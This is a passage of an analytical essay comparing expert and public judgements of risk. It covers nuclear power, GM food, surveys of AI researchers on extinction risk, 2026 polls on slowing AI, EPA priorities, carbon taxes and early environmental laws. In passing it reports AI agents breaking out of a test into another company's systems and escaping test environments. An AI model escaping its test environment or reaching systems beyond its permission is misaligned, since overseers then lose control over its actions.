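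All four groups, including the experts, gave similar ratings on the nine scales behind the map of dread and the unknown, and they put nuclear power at or near the bad end of nearly every scale. But none of the nine scales was related to how risky the experts judged a hazard to be. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what "risk" means. A League member who called nuclear power the greatest risk could have agreed with the experts that it killed few people in an average year.

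Experts and the public also disagreed about facts. When lay people imagined a disastrous year for nuclear power, nearly 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it were about two million to one in any year with 100 reactors running. Lay people may have included later deaths from cancer, which "prompt deaths" leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power thought a serious accident was likely within their lifetimes.

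Someone with these beliefs could rank nuclear power as far riskier than the experts did, even when judging only by expected deaths. One accident in 50 years that kills 100,000 people averages 2,000 deaths a year, while the accident in the Reactor Safety Study averages one death every 600 years. But about 50,000 Americans died on the roads each year, so a person who expected 2,000 nuclear deaths a year and cared only about the total would have ranked cars first, and the League ranked them second. Its members seem to have disagreed with the experts about the facts and also to have cared about more than the number of deaths.

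### Fifteen experts

The claim that experts count deaths while the public responds to dread rests on very few experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, found only nine studies that had compared the two groups. They concluded there was little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits known to correlate with judgements of risk. Experts tend to be well-paid, highly educated men, and such men see less risk in most things, whether or not they have expertise in them.

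The 15 experts in the 1979 study included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer. None of them could have been an expert on every hazard they ranked, since the list included contraceptives, mountain climbing and reactors. Their rankings closely matched annual deaths, but this may show only that they remembered the statistics well. Sjöberg called the idea that experts judge risk simply by the number of deaths an urban legend. In his Swedish surveys, specialists in nuclear waste saw much less risk in it than the public did, but much the same factors predicted both groups' ratings.

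For familiar causes of death, we can check whether experts or the public are more accurate. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often 41 causes of death occurred. Participants generally knew which causes were common and which were rare. But they thought accidents killed as many people as diseases, though diseases killed about 15 times as many, and they greatly overestimated deaths from tornadoes and botulism.

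The 15 risk assessors came closer to the true figures than lay people did. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) noted in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments* that no other study had tested whether experts judge risks more accurately, so they compared underwriters, whose job is to price risks, with university students. Both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood. Wright and colleagues questioned the assumption that experts are better at judging the size of a risk. If underwriters have no clear advantage over students on causes of death, for which there are plenty of statistics, we should not assume that experts have an advantage on risks without such data.

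### When experts worry more

Experts sometimes see more risk than the public does. Even in the 1979 rankings, they rated X-rays, surgery and swimming riskier than any lay group did. The public worried less than the experts about X-rays, a familiar medical use of radiation, and more about nuclear power, an unfamiliar industrial one.

Genetically modified food is the standard example of a risk that worries the public much more than it worries scientists. In a 2015 Pew Research Center report, 88% of scientists said such food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. The scientists were members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science and came from every field, so most knew about modified crops from reading and from colleagues, much as an interested lay person would. Their answers are useful evidence of what the scientific community believes, but they are not all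 independent assessments of the food's safety.

Nanotechnology shows the opposite pattern. Scheufele and colleagues (2007) found that about 30% of American nanotechnology scientists were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public. For new kinds of pollution, the figures were about 20% and 15%. But *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a Swiss-led study, also from 2007, in which 46 experts saw less risk in nanotechnology than 375 lay people did. The two results are compatible if the direction of the gap depends on the harm. Scientists knew that hardly anyone had tested what happens when people inhale loose nanoparticles, while most of the public had never heard of the problem and so did not worry about it.

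Expertise can therefore increase fear by drawing attention to a danger the public has missed, or reduce it by correcting an exaggerated one. A single survey question about "the risks of nanotechnology" may hide both effects.

### American adults and AI specialists

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew study, is the largest comparison of public and expert views on AI in the United States. It is based on surveys of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. Pew found the experts by listing people who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences, which covered business, ethics and policy as well as engineering.

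| View | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
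| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |

The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, but just as worried about inaccurate information and bias, which AI systems were already producing. The groups differed more about AI's benefits and its later effects on society. The experts were sometimes more pessimistic about jobs. For example, 62% of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, probably because the experts knew more about self-driving vehicles.

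Rowe and Wright's objection applies here too, and can be partly checked against Pew's figures. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the experts must have been men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to 33. The difference in sex therefore explains about a sixth of the gap. Even the female experts were more hopeful than men in the general public, 22% of whom expected a positive impact. Education and income may explain some of the rest. So may self-interest, since the experts already had careers in AI.

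Experts and the public also disagreed about how often people already interact with AI. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, nearly 80% of experts thought Americans did so at least several times a day, while only 27% of adults said they did. The experts may have been right, because search engines and news feeds also use AI without people noticing. But people who don't notice the useful applications won't count them as benefits.

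None of these questions was about catastrophe, so the very large gap Pew found in general optimism does not show that experts and the public disagree as much about whether AI could escape human control.

### Seventy-one futures

Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements, which ranged from driving cars to destroying humanity. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) dates the public's answers to early 2023, so the results describe opinion at the start of the chatbot boom.

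On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts on average rated the statements as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). The pattern was different for the most frightening statements. In the last two columns, −100 means as bad as possible.

| Within ten years, AI... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
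|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | −78 | −43 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | −51 | −46 |

The experts thought all three outcomes less likely than the public did, but they also thought them worse. Brauner and colleagues write that the public felt more negative about AI destroying humanity, but their own ratings show that the experts felt more negative.

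The public rated the destruction of humanity at only −43 for value. Few people can think it just moderately bad, so many respondents probably answered carelessly or misread the scale, which pulled the average towards zero. Their answers would have pulled the likelihood ratings towards zero too. A rough correction is to assume that everyone who was paying attention rated the destruction of humanity at −100 for value, and that the other answers averaged zero on both questions. The likelihood rating among attentive people would then be about −46 for the public and −94 for the experts. The public still seems considerably more worried, but with only about 25 experts rating each statement, the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

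Brauner and colleagues averaged each person's ratings and used perceived risk and benefit to predict how positively the person saw AI overall. In the study's most quoted result, benefit counted about three times as much as risk among the experts and twice as much among the public. This seems to show that experts dismiss danger.

But this result depends on how the ratings are averaged. In an appendix, the researchers averaged the ratings for each statement and tested whether people viewed the riskier ones less favourably. Risk had almost the same weight in both groups (−0.48 for experts and −0.50 for the public), and benefit had somewhat more weight than risk in both. Experts who see more danger in AI than their colleagues do are only slightly less favourable towards it, but experts rate the more dangerous uses of AI lower by about as much as the public does.

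The evidence is firmer that experts are more likely than the public to see AI as both useful and dangerous. The correlation between a person's risk and benefit ratings was −0.64 for the public and only −0.30 for the experts. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. If lay people judge AI's risks and benefits by a general feeling about it, as the affect heuristic predicts, experts apparently do so less.

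Experts and the public sometimes make similar forecasts about things that have never happened, but they may still differ about how dangerous those things would be. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI would have experiences of its own, such as pleasure and pain. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, while the median member of the public put it at 30% and 60%. Overall, the forecasts did not differ significantly, but 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI systems.

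### Three per cent or half?

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other about the risk of extinction. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers around the world, asking them to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Of the 3,718 who did, 3.4% named existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs.

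Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

One survey can suggest that half of AI researchers fear extinction and another that hardly any do, and both could be accurate because their questions differed. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be certain that criminals are using AI to defraud pensioners today, and would name fraud if asked for only one worry. Rethink Priorities found the same pattern among the public. Few people chose AI as the most likely cause of extinction, although many thought it a possible one.

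The figure of 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It put 4.0% of answers under "alignment and control", meaning whether AI will do what people want, 2.0% under "advanced AI", 1.6% under unspecified safety fears and 1.0% under human disempowerment. One answer could go into as many as three categories, so these four and the 3.4% category together cover at most 12% of respondents. Even 12% would be a small minority, though larger than the share who named any single worry on the list.

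In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers, "Our survey suggests not". This is too strong, because the survey asked researchers what concerned them most, not whether they were concerned about extinction. Some dismissed the danger outright. One respondent who feared malicious use added that a rogue superintelligence was not the worry. Most of the others did not mention the danger.

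O'Donovan's team criticises the survey by Grace and colleagues because an organisation that focuses on existential risk ran it, and because asking for a number treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. These criticisms have some merit. People who have never considered a question may give a small round number because zero seems arrogant. The wording also affected the answers in a way that is hard to justify. The median was 5% when the question was about AI causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, and 10% when it was about this happening because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the group had no settled estimate.

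The two surveys together also do not fit the old idea that experts judge risk by expected deaths. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million, far more than anybody expects from misinformation or fraud. If researchers ranked their worries that way, everyone who really believed in a 5% chance would have named extinction. Either many of them do not take their own number seriously, or they worry most about harms that are near and certain. Voters seem to do the same, since a quarter of those in Jain's poll called extinction likely without making AI a priority. When Pew asked Americans to name the main risks of AI in their own words, they too mostly named risks other than extinction, such as the loss of human skills and relationships.

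A better survey would ask the same researchers both questions, in random order, and let them answer "I have no idea". The results would show how many of those who say 10% also call extinction their greatest worry, and whether having to state a probability makes people more likely to call it that.

UCL's researchers and the British public ranked the same three everyday harms highest: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. They differed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of the researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Like the American results, this suggests that the public and the experts disagree more about whether AI will do any good than about which harms to fear.

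### Who is an expert on something that has never happened?

Surgeons and weather forecasters learn from seeing how their past judgments turned out, but nobody has had such practice with human extinction. An engineer who trains language models knows a lot about how they work, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on biological weapons, power grids and how governments behave in a crisis, which the engineer may know little about.

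Experts who have to go beyond their data can be as overconfident as anyone else. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which people saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The researchers removed several major causes, such as ignition faults, from some copies. People who saw these copies should have put many more failures under "all other problems", but they barely noticed anything was missing. Mechanics with about 15 years of experience did little better than lay people. In another test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

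In the 1970s the physicist John Holdren argued from such failures that very small probabilities are hard to believe because the analysis behind them may be wrong. If engineers calculate that a disaster has a one in a million chance each year, but there is a 1% chance that they missed something and the true figure is one in 1,000, the overall chance is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possible mistake. The same reasoning limits how much confidence anyone can place in an AI researcher's estimate of a 0.01% chance of extinction. It does not support a high estimate either, since an argument for catastrophe can also contain mistakes.

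Self-selection is a further problem, because people choose their careers partly according to what they already believe. Suppose there are 100 equally well-informed students, and half put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% and half at 1%. Ten of the worried students go into AI safety and ten into building AI. Of the unworried students, one goes into safety and 30 into building AI. In a later survey, the safety researchers would put the risk at 18% on average and the developers at 6%, even if neither group had learned anything since they were students. Critics could cite this survey to argue either that only doom-mongers study the danger or that developers are blind to it.

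Of the researchers UCL invited to take its survey, 7.6% started it and about 5% completed it. Those with strong views about AI and society were probably more likely to respond, though it is hard to say which way their views would lean. Three quarters of the final sample worked in universities or research organisations.

Experts' employment seems to matter for some of their opinions but not others. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Yet UCL found that about the same small share of researchers in universities and in industry named existential risk. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found that 31% of 76 AI practitioners, but only 4% of 212 members of the public, thought companies should be free to train AI on copyrighted work without consent. They suggest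 a conflict of interest, since practitioners' careers may benefit from the data. The sample was small and partly recruited through social media, but expertise should carry little weight on this question anyway, because knowing how to train a model doesn't help anyone decide what writers are owed.

Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, who gave warnings in September 2026, could see things inside Anthropic that most academics could not. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they worried about safety, so the company attracts people who already take the danger seriously. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade was higher than the median of the 2023 survey, which set no time limit in its main version. Other prominent researchers reject the premise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will depend on how people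 and institutions use it. O'Donovan's team thinks its respondents mostly see AI this way.

We can't infer from either view what the typical researcher now believes. The surveys by UCL, Pew, and Grace and colleagues all date from 2023 or 2024, before AI agents broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Researchers may have become much more worried since then, as American liberals have, or their level of worry may have changed little because they already expected such incidents.

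Experts' fears also influence the public's. People have never seen an AI catastrophe, so much of what they believe about one comes from films or researchers. Neri and Cozman, whose work Brauner and colleagues cite, argued in 2019 that experts who speak publicly about existential threats amplify the public's sense of them, even without a disaster. When the public is more alarmed than the average researcher, it may be because people are listening to the more alarmed researchers. If so, the gap between the public and experts partly reflects disagreement among experts, which averaging their answers does not resolve.

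One way to find out whom to trust would be to ask safety researchers, developers and members of the public to predict events that will be settled within a year or two, such as how many times AI agents will escape their test environments. A group that consistently predicted better would deserve more attention, but it might still be wrong about extinction, because a person can be good at predicting small failures without knowing whether they will ever add up to a large one.

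## Policies that experts favour and policies that the public favours

People can agree about how dangerous something is and still want different laws. An economist and a van driver may both expect climate change to do great harm, yet the economist wants a tax on fuel and the driver wants the government to make carmakers build cleaner vans. Teaching the driver climate science would not persuade him to support the tax, because he already accepts the science. If he did not believe climate change was dangerous, no redesign of the tax would win him over. To understand a dispute over policy, we need to know whether people disagree about the danger, the remedy or both.

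### What the EPA's staff thought of its priorities

In 1986 Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, asked 75 of the agency's professionals to compare 31 environmental problems. They considered cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature and losses such as haze and corroded statues. Their 1987 report, *Unfinished Business*, concluded that the EPA's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched the staff's own risk estimates, according to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*. The staff thought indoor air pollution and global warming were relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites a relatively low one. In polls, the public ranked them the other way round.

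*RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News #16*, an Environmental Research Foundation newsletter for campaigners against toxic waste, lists the poll results that the EPA used. The public was highly concerned about chemical waste and accidents at chemical plants, moderately concerned about pesticides and oil spills, and not very concerned about consumer products. In 1987 experts were more worried than the public about global warming, which was still mostly a forecast, with hardly any past cases to count.

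The comparison does not show that the EPA was wasting its money, because the staff estimated the risks that remained under existing controls. Their report accepted that spending on a low risk might be what kept it low. Suppose a clean-up programme reduces deaths from waste sites from 100 a year to 5, while indoor air kills 50 people a year and has no programme. Indoor air looks ten times as dangerous, but moving all the money to it would save at most 50 lives a year and lose 95. To set a budget, officials need to know how many deaths the next million dollars would prevent, which the staff did not try to estimate.

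The match between spending and public opinion does not mean that officials were following the polls. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, blamed the agency's priorities on detailed instructions in the law, pressure from politicians and the public, bureaucratic habits, and poor data. Some of the public's influence therefore came through Congress, which created Superfund after the alarm at Love Canal.

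The comparison was still influential. Thomas's successor, William Reilly, had a committee of 39 scientists and other experts review it, and EPA Journal (1991) discussed whether Congress and the agency should use such rankings to set priorities. LSU Law describes the report as a "cudgel" in the later fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protections. A ranking of risks is a weak argument for requiring that analysis, since it doesn't include the costs or benefits of acting on the risks.

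### Why voters resist a carbon tax

A carbon tax charges polluters for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. If the tax is $50, a factory that can avoid a tonne for $20 will do so, while one that would have to spend $200 will pay the tax. Emissions are therefore cut where it is cheapest to cut them. Fuel-economy rules, by contrast, apply only to vehicles and give nobody a reason to drive less. Most economists think the tax is a much cheaper way to achieve the same reduction.

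*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared the answers of a panel of economists with those of a representative sample of Americans. The two groups differed by 35 percentage points on average, and differences in ideology and personal characteristics explained only part of this gap. *Comparing the opinions of economic experts and the general public* (Said, 2016) plotted the results. The vast majority of economists preferred a carbon tax to car standards, while the vast majority of the public preferred the standards. Across all 19 questions, the two groups' levels of agreement correlated at −0.47, which is barely statistically significant with so few questions.

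The gap between economists and the public was largest on the questions where economists agreed most with one another. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it may seem that the public rejects what experts know best. If economists split evenly on a question, the public can differ from them by at most 50 percentage points, but if they all agree, the gap can reach 100.

Telling people what the economists thought made little difference to their answers. Sumo (2013), in a summary for the University of Chicago's business school, explains that people knew cutting emissions would cost them something, but would rather pay more for cars than for petrol. They also doubted that the government would spend the tax revenue as wisely as they would themselves. Economists usually assume that consumers will get the revenue back.

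Doubt that the government will return the revenue can turn a sensible person against a carbon tax. Suppose a tax of $50 per tonne costs the average household $1,000 a year, and the government promises to share the revenue equally. A household that emits 12 tonnes would pay $600 and get $1,000 back, a gain of $400. If its members expect the government to keep the money, they expect to lose $600, and could vote against the tax even if they believe everything the economists say about it and the climate.

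The best evidence on what people want from climate policy comes from *Fighting Climate Change* (2025), for which Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Three beliefs predicted support for carbon taxes and other measures: that the policy would reduce emissions, that it would not hurt poorer households, and that it would not leave the respondent's own household worse off. People might adopt these beliefs to justify a policy they already like, so the researchers also showed short videos to randomly chosen participants. Explaining how the policies worked and who would benefit raised support more than a video about the damage from climate change, which had little effect.

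People find it easier to believe a video than a government, though. Canada introduced a charge on household fuels in 2019 and returned most of the revenue to households, many of which got back more than they paid. The charge became so unpopular that the government abolished it in 2025.

### Should experts or the public decide?

Stephen Breyer, who joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, thought the public had too much influence over which risks the government tackled. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he argued that public alarm, pressure from Congress and the caution of regulators reinforce one another, so the government spends huge sums on tiny risks while neglecting larger ones. As a judge, he had heard a case about a waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year. The dispute was over spending another $9.3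 million to raise that to 245 days, though the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer proposed a small corps of career civil servants, partly protected from politics, who would compare risks across agencies and move money to where it would save the most lives.

Sunstein agreed that experts should be more insulated from public alarm, and wanted agencies to add up the costs and benefits of a rule before adopting it. This would force officials to consider the probability of a harm, which frightened people tend to neglect. It can also justify stricter rules when the public is too calm, as it was about indoor air pollution.

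In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a critical review of one of Sunstein's books, Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues argued that when people call a hazard risky, they are often also judging who profits from it, who has to bear it and what kind of society it belongs to. Someone might know that radon kills more people than a chemical dump and still want the dump dealt with first, because a company put it there without the neighbours' consent. A toxicologist can correct that person's figures but has no special authority on how much blame or consent should matter. Officials who count only deaths are making a value judgement without admitting it.

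Sunstein replied that values do not excuse mistakes about facts. If people believe that soil is poisonous because they dislike the company that owns it, the government should not act as though it is. Kahan's experiments support this reply, since they show that values change what people believe about the facts, not only how much they care about them. In the New Hampshire case, it is hard to name a value that would justify spending another $9.3 million on a swamp. But Sunstein's reply works only when somebody knows the facts.

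Breyer's civil servants would have no death statistics to consult for a speculative risk, and a cost-benefit analysis can come out almost any way. Suppose a rule that slows AI development would cost $100 billion. American agencies value a life saved at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The rule would be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 800,000. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so whether the rule passes depends on whether the analyst already thinks it might work. Opponents could make the same calculation for disasters that slower AI might fail to prevent.

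Insulating the experts from politics would not help much. The people who know most about the newest AI systems tend to work for the companies that sell them. A government could appoint outsiders, but it would have to choose between researchers who expect a catastrophe and researchers who consider AI a normal technology. That choice would largely determine the committee's conclusions, so the political fight would move from the rules to the appointments.

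The case for public judgement is stronger when facts are scarce, because decisions then depend more on values. Engineers know no better than nurses how much worse extinction would be than the deaths it involves, or how much economic growth is worth giving up for a safer century. However, this argument assumes that people have settled judgements for the government to respect. They may not have them about extinction, since the priority Americans gave to preventing it in Coleman's surveys depended heavily on how the question was asked.

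The public does not seem eager to take the decision away from scientists. In the July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans said on average that policy debates should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of AI, found that people preferred to have scientific bodies and regulators decide. But people who say they want science to decide may be assuming, as Kahan found, that the science supports their own view.

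### What Americans want done about AI

In September 2026, after the warnings from AI insiders, several pollsters asked Americans how fast AI should develop, but offered them quite different choices. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from a probability panel, published in October. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* reports that Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a *Politico* poll in which people could agree that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked which of two things they prioritised more.

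| Poll | What it asked about | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | What AI companies in the US should do | 30% stop for now, 47% slow down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing AI development | 55% good, 13% bad |
| *Politico* | Whether to pause development | 48% pause |
| *Trump and AI* | Top priority for AI | 76% safety, 12% innovation |

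All five polls found more people on the side of caution, but their figures for how many Americans want AI development to stop differ. The *Politico* figure is 48%, while only 30% chose Quinnipiac's option to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". Quinnipiac's figure is probably lower because its respondents could choose to slow down instead. When the only choices are pausing and carrying on, many people who would prefer something in between apparently choose the pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

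Support for rules was even broader than support for slowing down. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it at least somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI, and three quarters of Reuters/Ipsos respondents thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in AP-NORC's survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

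Four-fifths of people called "human control" very important, which is unsurprising for such an agreeable phrase. A more specific question gives a better idea of what they mean by it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, with no human supervising, on matters such as hiring, loans, college admission or parole. More than a quarter of the same population used AI every day. People seem willing to take advice from AI but not to let it make decisions about them.

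Republicans and Democrats differ more about the pace of AI development than about the goal of safety. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats prioritised safety, but in AP-NORC's survey 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. The *Politico* poll found a similar difference among supporters of the two presidential candidates. Of Donald Trump's voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 44% wanted a pause, while 40% wanted development to continue for its benefits. So at least 16% of them saw the risk without supporting a pause, much as some people believe in climate change but dislike carbon taxes.

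### When slowing down has a price

A poll question about slowing AI development measures little more than whether people like caution if it mentions no drawback. Quinnipiac tried to include one by asking about making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". It found that 86% supported this and 9% opposed it. But 77% of respondents wanted AI companies to stop or slow down anyway, so most of them would have seen the slowdown as another benefit.

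The threat of losing to China is a more serious test, and Trump has given it as a reason not to slow down. The questions below all mention foreign competition. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the Fox News result. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters from April 2026. America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, asked its question some years earlier.

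| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Safe and responsible development, or keeping a lead over other countries | 73% to 23% |
| Change Research | Stricter rules, even at the possible cost of America's lead | A majority for stricter rules |
| New Majority | Limits, or development as fast as possible, after considering a Chinese lead | 50% to 33% |

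Support for caution looks weaker when the question makes the downside clearer. The Fox News and Reuters/Ipsos polls asked people to choose between two good things, so someone could pick safety while assuming the country would keep its lead. The *Politico* poll asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the public was split on this question, although most of the same people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

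Different pollsters asked these questions at different times, so the differences may have causes other than wording. The New Majority survey is more informative because it asked the same people twice. At first, 19% wanted AI to develop as quickly as possible, and 33% did after considering the threat of China leading the world in AI. This 14-point increase is large, but the pollster had presented only one side of the argument, and half of the voters still wanted limits.

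Many people may also doubt that the United States leads in AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that Americans were three times as likely to say China was ahead in AI as to say the United States was, though many were unsure. Respondents who think China is ahead would not see choosing safety as giving up a lead. Others may not mind losing the lead, since only 43% told Pew it was extremely or very important for their country to be the world's leader in AI.

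None of these polls mentioned a downside that people would notice in their own lives. A pollster could ask three randomly chosen groups about the same slowdown, telling the first nothing about downsides, the second that new cancer drugs would arrive three years later, and the third that their household would be $500 a year poorer. Experience with carbon taxes suggests that the third group would be by far the least enthusiastic, and that the pollster should also ask whether they believed the figure.

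### What AI experts want

Pew's 2024 study of American adults and AI specialists found that the specialists were far more hopeful about AI, but the two groups had similar concerns about regulation. Just under 60% of each were more worried that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would go too far.

Experts and the public probably disagree more about speed. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Roughly a third chose a slower rate than the current one, and slightly more chose a faster one. Among the public, people who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast outnumbered those who said too slow by eight to one. The surveys are three years apart and used different questions, so the gap in 2026 could be smaller, but only a large change in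 researchers' opinions would close it. The polls from September 2026 cannot settle the matter because none of them put the same questions to a sample of AI experts.

Specialists in AI policy come closer to sharing the public's enthusiasm for safety standards. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 people from AI companies, universities and campaign groups to judge 50 proposed safety practices, and 51 people replied. 98% of respondents agreed that leading AI companies should assess the risks of a model before releasing it, test it for dangerous abilities and let outsiders audit it. People who work on AI safety were more likely to receive the survey and probably more likely to answer it, so the results are weak evidence of what the thousands of researchers who simply build AI systems think.

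AI practitioners are sometimes more permissive than the public when a policy affects their own work, as Loakman and Lin found with copyright. That disagreement is about who should benefit from writers' work, and it would remain even if the two groups agreed about every danger.

Joint statements are poor evidence of what experts as a group want, because they don't show how many people refused to sign. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A short statement on the risk of extinction from AI two months later attracted more of the field's leading figures, perhaps because it proposed no policy. The heads of AI companies who called for a slowdown in September 2026 know more than most people about the danger, but they also compete with one another. Each would lose less from a slowdown that binds everyone than from slowing down alone.

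Another statement, from October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, did not say how many scientists would have to agree, or which ones. They would also have to choose a poll question to measure public support, and their choice could change the result. In September 2026, 30% of Americans seemed to want AI companies to hold back when the question was about stopping, 48% when it was about pausing, and 77% when it was about at least slowing down.

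## How environmental concern won laws and then divided the parties

Broad public support for a rule, such as Americans now give to safety standards for AI, does not always lead to one. It did around 1970, when the American environmental movement had wide support and Congress passed strict pollution laws with hardly any opposition. In 1987 governments agreed on a treaty to protect the ozone layer from a danger that scientists had first predicted by calculation. Climate change, however, now divides Republicans and Democrats more than almost any other issue.

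### Smog, oil and a burning river

In 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson warned in *Silent Spring* that DDT and other pesticides were killing birds and might harm people. Much of the pollution that angered Americans was easier to notice. Smog stung people's eyes in Los Angeles, and oil from an undersea well covered beaches near Santa Barbara in early 1969. That June the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire. The fire lasted about half an hour and did less damage than earlier ones there, but it became a symbol of how dirty the country's rivers were.

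Campaigners turned public anger about environmental damage into organised protest. Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator, proposed a national day of teaching and protest and recruited a Republican congressman, Pete McCloskey, to chair it with him. This became the first Earth Day, in April 1970, and about 20 million people took part.

Between 1969 and 1976 Congress passed laws on air, water, endangered species, drinking water and toxic chemicals. The clean air law of 1970 passed the Senate with no votes against it and the House with one (Guber 2017, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change*). President Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it and set up the EPA, perhaps more from expediency than conviction. When he vetoed the Clean Water Act in 1972 because of its cost, Congress overrode him.

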